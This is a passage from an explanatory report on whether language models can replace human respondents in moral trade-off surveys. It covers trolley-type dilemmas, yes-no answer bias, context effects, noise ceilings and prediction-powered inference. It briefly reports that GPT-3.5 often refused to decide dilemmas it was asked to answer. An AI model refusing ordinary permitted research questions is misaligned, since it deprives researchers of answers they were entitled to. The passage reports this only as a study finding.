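Both the panels and the fine-tuned models need human data from the countries they are meant to simulate. The World Values Survey covers about 66 countries and territories, roughly half as many as the Moral Machine comparison. A researcher who wants to simulate respondents from a country with no survey data therefore has to rely on a persona prompt alone, and these are the countries where models seem to be least accurate.

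## What happens when a moral rule conflicts with a better outcome?

Most of the nine Moral Machine features describe who will be saved. A designer writing a formula to score a system's choices also needs to know how heavily to penalize the system for breaking a rule itself, and driving dilemmas reveal little about that. The law feature records whether the pedestrians broke a rule, not whether the car did. Giving it a large weight makes the car less likely to save jaywalkers but doesn't make the car stop at red lights. The choice to swerve is more relevant, because a car that swerves kills someone who would otherwise have lived. But people's slight preference for staying on course doesn't cleanly measure how much they object to this, because other features varied too.

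### The switch and the footbridge

Philosophers call a view utilitarian if it judges acts by their results, and deontological if it holds that some duties bind whatever the results. To isolate how much breaking a rule matters, they compare cases with the same outcomes but different acts. The standard pair is the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Pulling the lever and pushing the large man both leave one person dead instead of five, so someone who cares only about outcomes should treat them alike. Many people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) cites experiments in which people judged a deliberate harm more severely when the agent used direct force.

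The logit model expresses the difference between the two cases as a weight. If 85% of people would pull the lever and 50% would push the man, the log-odds are 1.73 and 0. Both cases save a net four lives, so the difference of 1.73 measures how much people object to whatever distinguishes pushing from pulling. Converting that weight into a number of lives would require cases with different net gains.

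Early models reproduced the direction of this difference. Engel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT intervened less often in the footbridge case than in the switch case. In 2024, *A moral Turing test* found that framing could move models' judgements away from the utilitarian answer, much as it does with people, and perhaps more so for GPT-3.5. But *MoCa* found in 2023 that newer models agreed with people more often overall but still weighed factors in a story, such as whether the harm was avoidable, differently from people.

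### Does GPT break the rule more often than people do?

Engel and colleagues gave 41 trolley-type dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. The models could intervene, sacrificing some people to save others, or do nothing. They intervened in 64% of answers, while people did so in 52%.

GPT-4 and o3-mini chose to intervene more often than GPT-3.5, which supplied 60% of the answers. Engel and colleagues also counted abstentions as decisions not to intervene. The pooled 64% therefore understates the gap for the two newer models.

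The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the reported significance test (t = 30) suggests. The test treats 20,498 GPT answers as independent, and its degrees of freedom imply that it counted the human figure once for each answer. But the answers cover only 41 dilemmas, and a different 41 could have produced a noticeably different average. Some of the human figures also come from a website of absurd trolley problems, whose visitors chose to play.

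The results for individual dilemmas are more convincing. GPT's intervention rate was close to the human rate in only a few dilemmas, and the human rate only weakly predicted GPT's. A model could match how often people break rules overall and still break them in different dilemmas than people do.

### Telling a model which principle to follow

Engel and colleagues, who are legal scholars and economists, worry that a judge using GPT would bring the model's values into the law, so they tested whether instructions could override those values. In one prompt, they described human dignity as an absolute principle that rules out any weighing of lives. This is roughly the position of German constitutional law, and the country's Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane. In a second prompt, they told the model to save as many lives as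 possible. In a third, they described dignity as important but said it could be weighed against other considerations.

With the absolute prompt, the share of interventions fell from 64% to 29%. Two thirds of the answers under that prompt came from GPT-3.5, which often refused to decide, and refusals again counted as not intervening. So the drop doesn't show that all three models adopted the principle. GPT-4 essentially ignored the principle and kept choosing the utilitarian option. o3-mini followed the absolute prompt but, according to Engel and colleagues, did not balance the two concerns when told to.

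Balancing is the important case for a formula that weighs rule violations against outcomes, because an absolute ban involves no such weighing. But the balancing prompt didn't specify how many lives should outweigh a violation of dignity, so there was no correct intervention rate. This vague instruction may partly explain o3-mini's failure. A better test would give the model a threshold ("break the rule only to save more than ten people") and check whether its choices change there.

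### Omission bias and the word "no"

Another comparison with people appears to have found the opposite. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to emulate people's decisions or give advice in realistic dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative American sample of 285 people. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Cheung and colleagues replicated this result in a second study with 490 people.

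Omission bias and respect for rules are easy to confuse. In the switch and footbridge cases, acting breaks the rule and doing nothing keeps it, so a respondent who refuses to push may object to killing or may just prefer inaction. Separating them takes some dilemmas in which keeping the rule requires action. Suppose that a respondent acts in 20% of dilemmas where acting breaks a rule and in 60% of dilemmas where acting keeps one. The log-odds are −1.39 and 0.41. If the two motives add up, then

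preference for acting = (−1.39 + 0.41) / 2 = −0.49

weight of the rule = (0.41 + 1.39) / 2 = 0.90

This invented respondent has some omission bias, but the rule moves her choices almost twice as strongly.

The second study also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded without changing the physical action. People showed no such tendency. In a survey that always asks "Should I do it?", a habit of answering "no" would look like omission bias. According to PsyPost, both biases appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. Cheung and colleagues, quoted by 404 Media, suggest that the yes-no bias may come from companies fine-tuning models to behave as a good chatbot should.

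The tendency to answer "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. The models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral labels with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers on the negative side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

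The problem remains in newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten frontier models on 20 dilemmas in which one course of action has better results and the other follows a moral rule. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the answers and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

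When "yes" was listed first and extended reasoning was off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the option with the better outcome 91 percentage points less often if that required answering "yes" than if it required answering "no". Huang attributes 70 points of this gap to the word and 21 to its position. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the model gave fewer usable answers than planned, but a researcher who used only one wording could have classified the model as either a strict rule-follower or a committed utilitarian, depending on the wording.

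GPT-5.6 Luna's results show that asking both ways isn't always enough. With extended reasoning off, its yes-no gap was only 8 points, which could be chance. With neutral labels, however, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points, leaning towards approving when asked whether it approved and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this tendency in the yes-no version.

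Extended reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points, but it didn't remove every bias in every model. Huang had more success removing the answer options. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and another model classified them. About 97.5% of the answers committed to a course of action, and two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The results also correlated with the models' separate ratings of how acceptable each course was (median 0.87). So the models have fairly stable positions on these dilemmas, but a single yes-or-no question is a poor way to measure them.

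### When the context changes but the act doesn't

A rule may weigh less when a friend is in danger or when the benefits of breaking it are vivid. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested this with 22 models and 302 dilemmas, each built on a moral rule such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" or "do your duty". In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They wrote up to three variants of each dilemma, keeping the two available actions the same.

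The table shows how much each variant raised the share of answers that broke the rule. The model averages come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three variants, while the human figures come from a survey of 132 people about 20 dilemmas.

| Variant | Change in the hostage case | People | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 8.3 points | 11.1 points | 9.1 points |
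| Emotional | the hostages scream and plead for help | 10.5 points | 5.8 points | 7.7 points |
| Relational | the hostages are your family | 12.2 points | 4.8 points | 6.3 points |

Both people and models shifted towards breaking the rule, but by different amounts. Family ties had the largest effect on people and the smallest on models. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, but this variant sometimes changes the outcome too. In the hostage case, it adds the prevention of further crimes as a new benefit, so some of the shift may be a response to a better outcome rather than to a more explicit description.

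The instructions may explain part of the difference. Sauter and Schirmer told people to go with their gut feeling, which could strengthen the effect of emotion and family. Their participants were also mostly young and European. When GPT-5.1 answered with extended reasoning, its shifts changed by at most 1.5 points, so a lack of deliberation probably doesn't explain its weak response to family ties.

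Sauter and Schirmer also compared models with people dilemma by dilemma. GPT-4o mini agreed with the human majority on 13 of the 20 base dilemmas, the most of any model, and GPT-5.1 agreed on 9. Agreement could also mean that both were undecided, because a dilemma counted as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of answers broke the rule. Models that agreed with people more often on the base dilemmas didn't always respond to added context more like people. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 7, but its shifts in the emotional variant had the highest correlation with the human shifts (0.61).

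Many of the other correlations were low, but the human data are too noisy to show that the models failed. Only about 33 people answered each version of a dilemma, so chance alone would typically move a measured shift by about 11 points. Judging by the published effect size, the human shifts in the consequentialist variant varied across dilemmas by about the same amount, so there may have been hardly any real variation for a model to match.

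When a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, people's answers differed a lot between variants, but the models' answers barely changed. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them defer to orders inside a story too. Descriptions of a dying patient's agony also changed people's answers more than those of most models. But some models went from never banning a controversial social media user to always doing so once the prompt mentioned the harm a ban would prevent.

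A designer can change these reactions without rewriting the prompt. Sauter and Schirmer compared the internal activity of a small Llama model on base dilemmas and their variants, then added or subtracted the average difference while the model answered. Subtracting it removed the effect of context, and adding it made the effect larger. The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. The designer still has to decide how strongly the model should react to context.

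### Judging someone responsible and acting on it

Surveys often ask people to rate how wrong an act was or how responsible someone is, but these ratings may not be reliable trade-off weights. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found that models can match people's ratings and then make different decisions. In their main experiment, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. Twelve models answered as participants in the study, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

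People rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on a five-point scale, and the models' average was 4.43. Models with extended reasoning also gave ratings close to people's for B's responsibility for the illness and for not getting the kidney, but the other models gave lower ones. Each participant then had to give the kidney to A, give it to B or let chance decide. Most people chose A, but the models overwhelmingly chose chance and rated it unfair to decide based on B's behaviour.

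Extended reasoning widened this gap. It brought most model families' ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but their allocations either did not change or moved further towards chance. The models were also more forgiving than people when the patient could not have known the risks.

This case sets equal treatment against the idea that careless people deserve less, and the models favor equal treatment. One patient gets a kidney either way, so breaking the rule wouldn't save more lives. The finding depended on the option to choose at random. If Hosseini and colleagues had forced a choice between A and B, as the Moral Machine forces a choice between two groups, the models might have picked A and appeared to agree with people.

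### Do models lean towards rules or outcomes?

As a group, models don't consistently favor either the rule or the better outcome, and OpenAI's models show this most clearly. In trolley-type dilemmas, GPT-4 and o3-mini broke the rule more readily than people did. But in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, four other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.1, broke it only 29% of the time on average, the lowest share of any company. Overall, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule, and newer releases from most companies kept it more often than older ones. People broke it in 57% of their answers to the 20 survey dilemmas.

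Differences between the models may account for some of this contrast, but the dilemmas probably matter more. In a trolley problem, the benefit of breaking the rule is certain and easy to count. All five frontier models that recently answered the classic switch case would divert the trolley. Many everyday dilemmas about deception, cheating or duty don't state the benefit so exactly, and a cautious model can treat it as uncertain. Models have also been trained on many discussions of trolley problems, which may affect their answers. A researcher could test these explanations by adding exact numbers of lives to the everyday dilemmas and removing them from unfamiliar versions of the trolley problem.

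Huang's results also count against dividing models into utilitarians and rule-followers. In every configuration, the ratings strongly favored the rule in some dilemmas and the better outcome in others. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which gave 15 models a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes, likewise found consistent preferences that matched neither the general public's views nor established moral theories.

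### What is a broken rule worth?

The published results don't show how many lives would outweigh a broken rule. Sauter and Schirmer kept the number of people fixed across variants, and Engel and colleagues' 41 dilemmas differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of that number.

The human survey does allow a smaller exchange rate, between two reasons for breaking a rule. In Sauter and Schirmer's logit model of the human answers, the coefficient is 0.678 when the beneficiary is family and 0.441 when the text spells out the benefits. The ratio is

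0.678 / 0.441 ≈ 1.5

A family tie shifted people's answers about one and a half times as much as an explicit statement of the benefits. With a standard error of about 0.13 on each coefficient, the ratio could be anywhere from slightly below 1 to above 2. There are no matching coefficients for the models, but dividing the shifts in the table gives rough ratios of 1.5 for people, 0.7 for closed models and 0.4 for open ones. If a designer wanted a system to reflect these human respondents, building it on the models' answers would probably give family ties too little weight relative to stated benefits.

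Finding the price of a rule in lives requires a survey that holds the act fixed and varies how many people it saves. For example, every dilemma could require pushing someone off a footbridge, with a net gain of 1, 2, 5, 20 or 100 lives. The simplest model is

log-odds of breaking the rule = b × net lives saved − r

where b is the weight of a life and r is the weight of the rule. The exchange rate is r / b, the number of lives at which the respondent is equally likely to break the rule or keep it. Suppose that 20% of people would push to save one life on balance, and 50% would push to save five. Then b is 0.35, r is 1.73 and the exchange rate is five lives. If people care less about each additional life, the model needs the logarithm of the number instead, which the wider range of numbers would reveal.

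Each dilemma should also appear in several wordings. Huang fits a similar curve with a parameter for how far the wording shifts the point of indifference. In a survey that varied the number of lives, this shift would be measured in lives. If a model starts breaking the rule at four lives when asked whether it approves, and at ten when asked whether it opposes, the estimated point of indifference is seven lives and the wording shifts it by three in either direction.

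The number of lives at which a model will break a rule is harder to estimate when the model is decisive. If the model keeps the rule at every number tested, the researcher learns only a lower limit. If it never breaks the rule at five lives but always does at twenty, the threshold could be anywhere in between, and the researcher would need to test more numbers in that range. She would also need a separate series for each rule, since the same kind of context can affect rules very differently. Spelling out the benefits raised the models' willingness to break "do not disable" by 13.9 points but "do not cheat" by only 0.4.

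## Does agreement with human answers show that a model can replace respondents?

An early argument for replacing people in moral surveys relied on a single correlation. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings with people's on 464 short moral scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings.

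Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a model could predict people's moral judgements. They showed GPT-3.5 sixteen rated scenarios as examples, tested it on the rest, and checked that it hadn't memorized the test scenarios. In one of the five datasets they could separate people by gender and age, and the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings stayed above 0.93 in every group. They suggest that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that are plain in the text, such as an intentional act, damage and a vulnerable victim.

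The researchers claimed less than their paper's title might suggest. They called the result an anecdote and expected that models would never fully replace people, but recommended using models to try out ideas, pilot questions and double-check findings from human data. They also counted any one model as a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's views to the most common one.

GPT-3.5's judgments differed from people's in some scenarios with competing intuitions. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Rating how wrong it is to steal a parking space doesn't require weighing one moral consideration against another, but every question in a moral trade-off survey does, so these mismatches matter a great deal for such surveys.

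A correlation over hundreds of scenarios can easily stay high despite such failures. Suppose the human averages have a standard deviation of 2.5 on a scale from −4 to 4. A model that matched them exactly on 454 scenarios and missed by 4 points, in random directions, on the other ten would still have a correlation of about 0.97.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 had done well because the scenarios resembled text it had learned from. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios while keeping most of the words, sometimes altering only a single letter. Unlike a neutral rewording, these edits should change the answer.

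A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. One of them, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Here are four of the items:

| Change in wording | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
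| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| setting traps for stray cats → for rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection → into one | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

The average human rating changed sign for 8 of the 30 acts, while GPT-4o mini's average rating changed sign for none. The next table gives the results for all 30.

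| Respondent | Average change after rewording | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

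CENTAUR's extra training on human data made almost no difference here, since its results are close to those of the Llama model it started from.

The original items were an easy test, and all four models did very well on them. People rated 16 of the acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad, with none in between. The published ratings imply that a respondent who gave every good act the same positive rating and every bad act the same negative one would have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. GPT-4o mini also scored 0.99. Its correlation with people was only 0.56 among the bad acts and −0.09 among the good ones, though both figures are imprecise because they rest on so few items. The overall 0.99 shows little more than that the model can tell good acts from bad ones, but a trade-off weight depends on how good or bad an act is.

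The reworded items also have problems. Some are bizarre, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people may have misread others. They rated helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection positively, which suggests that many read it as the sentence they expected. People also disagreed more about the reworded acts, and the acts' average ratings were closer together, which tends to lower any correlation. The evidence for Llama and CENTAUR is mixed. Their original and reworded ratings were not significantly more correlated than people's after correction for multiple tests, but their ratings and people's followed significantly different regression lines.

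These examples refute the claim by CENTAUR's developers that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", since one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about every experiment. They don't show that models fail in every survey, because Schröder and colleagues chose sentences that look familiar but mean something else, and none of the four models is recent.

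However, trade-off surveys depend on the ability that these items test. A survey measures how much age matters by replacing "elderly" with "young" and keeping the rest of the dilemma the same. A model that responded only to the overall wording would give every feature a weight near zero. In driving dilemmas, GPT-4 reacts to some of these swaps more strongly than people do. So a model can respond to small changes in one kind of material and miss them in another. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human answers in every new application, and their evidence supports that advice better than it supports the sweeping claim in their paper's title.

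### A perfect correlation with the wrong exchange rate

Even a model with a correlation of 1 can get an exchange rate badly wrong. Suppose that people and a model rate how serious three outcomes are:

| Outcome | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One broken traffic rule | 3 | 1.5 |
| One injury | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| One death | 6 | 7.5 |

Both sets of ratings average 4.5 and the correlation between them is exactly 1, but the model's ratings are twice as spread out. As a result, a death counts as much as two broken rules in the human ratings and as much as five in the model's. If a designer put these ratings into the formula a self-driving car uses to compare actions, the car would break at most one rule to save a life with the human ratings and up to four with the model's.

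Doubling each human rating, to 6, 9 and 12, would have kept the exchange rate at two. The exchange rate changes here because the model's ratings are spread further from their average, which lowers the smallest rating and raises the largest. The correlation is the same in both cases because it ignores the level and spread of the ratings.

Many rating scales have no natural zero. On a scale from −4 to 4, an act rated −4 isn't twice as bad as one rated −2 in any useful sense. This is a good reason to estimate weights from choices and to compare a model's exchange rates with people's instead of correlating ratings.

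### Too little disagreement

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (2023), Almeida, Nunes and colleagues repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4's answers were closest to people's overall, but their correlation with the human averages ranged from 0.96 in an experiment on deception to 0.58 in one on consent. The models' answers also usually varied less than people's.

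In one experiment, the chairman of a company starts a profitable program without caring how it affects the environment. The program harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. Of the human participants, 82% thought the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% thought he had helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro answered every time that the harm was intentional and the help was not. The models reproduced a surprising human finding but exaggerated it, with a difference of 100 percentage points instead of 59.

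When models' answers vary too little, this also inflates the measures psychologists use to report the size of an effect. A common one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. A one-point difference between two groups gives a d of 0.67 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but a d of 2 if it is 0.5. In an experiment on hindsight, where people judge a careless act more harshly once they know it ended badly, the largest human effect was 0.83, while most of the models' effects were between 1.4 and 6.

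One exception is the experiment that asked whether someone had broken a rule, where the models' answers varied almost as much as people's, with average standard deviations of 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people. Almeida and colleagues had also raised GPT-4's temperature above its default to get more varied answers, so the amount of variation partly reflects that choice.

If a model's answers vary less than people's, they can mislead a researcher who uses the model only to plan a human survey. The number of participants she needs is proportional to the variance of their answers. If the standard deviation of the model's answers is half that of people's answers, she will recruit only a quarter of the participants she needs.

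Language models can also produce effects that people do not show. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures held for one model, a significant result from it would give almost no information about whether people show the effect. Reproducing known effects is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace respondents, unless the model also produces null results where people do.

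### Two conditions for substitution

Hullman and colleagues, drawing on an econometric framework by Ludwig and colleagues, discuss two conditions that would have to hold for a researcher to analyse a model's answers exactly as if people had given them.

The first condition is that there is no training leakage, meaning the model hasn't learned from the scenarios the researcher wants to study. If the test questions were in its training data, its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on new ones. The companies behind the largest commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check for leakage directly. A researcher can instead use a model with documented training data, train her own, or write new questions after the model's training has ended. The first two options usually mean giving up the models that imitate people best.

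A researcher can avoid this condition by defining a finite set of scenarios in advance, drawing a random sample from it and collecting human answers to that sample. She uses one part of the sample to choose a prompt and the other to measure how well the model predicts the answers. This gives a fair estimate for the whole set even if the model has memorized some of it, because the sample contains memorized scenarios in the same proportion. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios outside the set.

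The second condition is that the model's errors must not bias the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose people spare the young group in 75% of dilemmas about age, which gives an AMCE of 0.5, and a model agrees with the human answer in 90% of them. If its errors go equally in both directions, it also spares the young in 75%, and the AMCE is correct. If all its errors favor the young, it spares them in 85%, and the AMCE is 0.7. The log-odds of sparing the young rise from 1.10 to 1.73, so the estimated weight of age is more than 50% too large.

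The same errors do more damage to a weak preference. If people spare women over men in 55% of dilemmas and a model with 90% accuracy always errs towards women, the AMCE goes from 0.1 to 0.3. The general formula for a comparison of two groups is

bias = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Here Z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and ε is the model's answer minus the human answer. The bias is zero only if the errors are unrelated to the feature under study.

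Errors that average out to zero don't show that a model can replace respondents. In a forced choice they always average out to zero, because every group that a model wrongly spares has a counterpart that it wrongly sacrifices. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

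Checking the second condition requires human answers to the same questions. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could be confident that the condition held would no longer need the simulation. A researcher who has some human answers can also use them to correct the model's bias statistically, instead of assuming the model has none.

### Do the conditions hold for the Moral Machine?

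The first condition almost certainly fails. Awad and colleagues published the human results in 2018, and a few sentences are enough to summarize them. Text-based dilemmas like Takemoto's may have new wording, but a model can match human answers to a dilemma it wasn't trained on if its training data included which side most people take.

Leakage is most serious when a researcher asks the model to predict people's choices. The model may predict them well only because it has learned the published results, in which case its accuracy is little evidence of how well it would predict answers about a consideration no one has surveyed. If the researcher asks for the model's own judgement, the model has no particular reason to repeat what it has read about the public. Large disagreements between the model and people in these tests, as in most of the driving studies, are therefore not evidence that the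 model doesn't know people's answers.

The Moral Machine suits the workaround unusually well. Its dilemmas form a finite set that software can sample at random, and human answers already exist, so a researcher could fairly measure how well a model predicts choices within that set. But a model is hardly needed there, because the weights people give each feature are already public. The workaround would be more useful for a new survey with its own list of features, if some people answered a random sample of its questions.

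The second condition also fails, at least for the models that researchers have tested. When GPT-4 chooses between humans and pets, for example, its errors lean towards the side that people already favour, so they inflate the estimated weight instead of cancelling out. The survey is meant to measure how much each feature matters, so errors that depend on the features bias the estimated weights.

### How well could any model do?

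People don't always give the same answer to the same question either, so it would be unfair to expect a model to predict a person's answers more reliably than that person repeats them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial questions, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and some changed far more often than others. They tended to change their answers more often when they found a decision hard or took longer over it.

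Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found something similar with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. They gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, and changed the characters' names so that fewer people would recognize the dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, 10% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, and in another dilemma 20% did. The overall correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

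Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, describes the noise ceiling as the best predictive performance that any model could reach, and warns that it is low in psychology. The ceiling is somewhat higher than the retest figures suggest, because a retest compares two noisy sessions, while a prediction is compared with only one. In standard measurement theory, a retest correlation of 0.66 means that someone who knew every participant's settled view could reach a correlation of about 0.81 with a single session. If people gave different answers to forced choices on two occasions 15% of the time, a perfect predictor would be right in between 85% of cases (if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few questions) and 92% (if it is spread evenly over all of them).

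This ceiling applies to predicting individuals' answers. Averaging over hundreds of people mostly cancels out each person's inconsistency, which is why a correlation as high as the 0.95 in Dillion and colleagues' comparison is possible.

Wavering does make human AMCEs smaller, though, and the retest figures give a rough estimate of the effect. If people answer against their settled view in a share e of dilemmas, the AMCE is multiplied by 1 − 2e. A 15% retest change, spread evenly across dilemmas, implies that e is roughly 8%. A settled preference of 0.71 for humans over pets would then appear as the 0.6 in the human data. GPT-4's value is above 0.9, so most of its exaggeration would remain after correcting for wavering.

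A fair test also needs a floor, the score of a simple method that uses no language model. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced them two weeks later. This sounds close to the ceiling, but it depends on how much a trivial guess would achieve. Suppose that people repeat 80% of their answers and a simulation predicts 68%, which is 85% as many. If always guessing the most common answer gets 60%, then

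(68 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 40%

So the simulation has covered only two fifths of the distance between guessing and the person's own consistency.

### How newer models compare with simple baselines

Two studies from 2026 include such floors, though both use ordinary surveys rather than moral trade-offs. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and on the World Values Survey. Its main floor was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

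On the American survey, the lookup table predicted 58.9% of individual answers. The best language model only tied with it, and a standard logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table got 39% to 40% and no language model got more than 28%. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the overall result.

The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers, especially when Chen and colleagues prompted them directly for the share of people choosing each option. This is encouraging for a designer who needs only the public's average answer to each question. But the models greatly exaggerated how strongly demographic characteristics predict answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks and up to 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.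 A designer who used these models to find out which group objects most to a rule would often pick the wrong one, because the simulation misidentified the highest-ranking group in half or more of the comparisons, depending on the model and the survey.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in questionnaires about work. A combined score measured how well the simulated answers reproduced the averages, correlations and group differences in the human data. The study included both an upper and a lower benchmark for comparison.

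| Source of the answers | Similarity to the human data |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.89 |
| Statistical program fitted to other respondents' answers | 0.82 |
| Best language model | 0.81 |

The simulated answers again varied too little. In four of seven cases, they also showed an indirect effect of one attitude on another where the human data showed none. The models could rarely reproduce the questionnaires word for word, and those that could didn't score higher, so memorized wording doesn't explain the results.

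Both baselines had an advantage over the language models because they learned from real people's answers to the same questions. A researcher with a new survey and no human data can't build such a baseline, and a language model might still predict answers better than a blind guess. But once she has collected enough human answers to validate a simulation, she can also fit a simple statistical model to them, and in these two studies that kind of model predicted people's answers at least as well as the language models did.

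## Can model answers reduce the number of people a survey needs?

Model answers can reduce the number of people a survey needs, but so far only slightly. Researchers can combine human answers with model predictions through prediction-powered inference, which uses the predictions to make an estimate more precise and the human answers to remove the model's bias. In published tests, adding language models' predictions has improved precision as much as surveying about 2% to 15% more people would.

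### How the correction works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people spare the young in dilemmas about age. Software has generated 11,000 such dilemmas. People have answered 1,000 of them, and nobody has seen the other 10,000. A model predicts the answer to all 11,000.

1. On the 10,000 unanswered dilemmas, the model predicts that people would spare the young 85% of the time.
2. On the 1,000 answered dilemmas, it predicts 86%, but people spared the young only 74% of the time. The model is therefore 12 points too high.
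3. Taking 12 points off 85% leaves an estimate of 73%.

The model's bias cancels out. If all its predictions were 5 points higher, both of its averages would rise by 5 points and the estimate would still be 73%. The estimate differs from the plain human figure of 74% only because the model's two averages differ by a point. That difference suggests that the answered dilemmas happened to favour the young slightly more than usual, perhaps because more of them had the old crossing on red.

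Hullman and colleagues give a more general formula with a tuning weight, λ, which controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = H − λ × (M₁ − M₂)

Here H is the average human answer, M₁ is the model's average prediction for the answered cases and M₂ is its average prediction for the unanswered ones. The example used λ = 1. The value that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = r × (s_H / s_M) × N / (n + N)

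where n is the number of human answers, N is the number of extra predictions, r is the correlation between predictions and human answers to the same cases, and s_H and s_M are the standard deviations of the human answers and the predictions. If the model is useless, r is zero, so λ is zero and the estimate is just the human average. The researcher has to estimate λ from her data, which costs a little precision, but almost none in a large sample.

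Leaving λ at 1 is riskier. With 1,000 people and 10,000 predictions that vary as much as human answers do, a useless model (r = 0) would make the estimate only as precise as a survey of 476 people without a model. A model with r = 0.35 would still reduce the precision to that of a survey of 714 people.

### How many people are the predictions worth?

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, give that name to a study that uses human subjects as the gold standard and treats model predictions as "potentially informative observations". They define a "PPI correlation" to measure how interchangeable the two are, and derive an effective sample size, the number of people who alone would give the same precision. For an average, with the best λ, it is

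effective sample size = n(n + N) / (n + N(1 − r²))

The table shows the result for 1,000 people.

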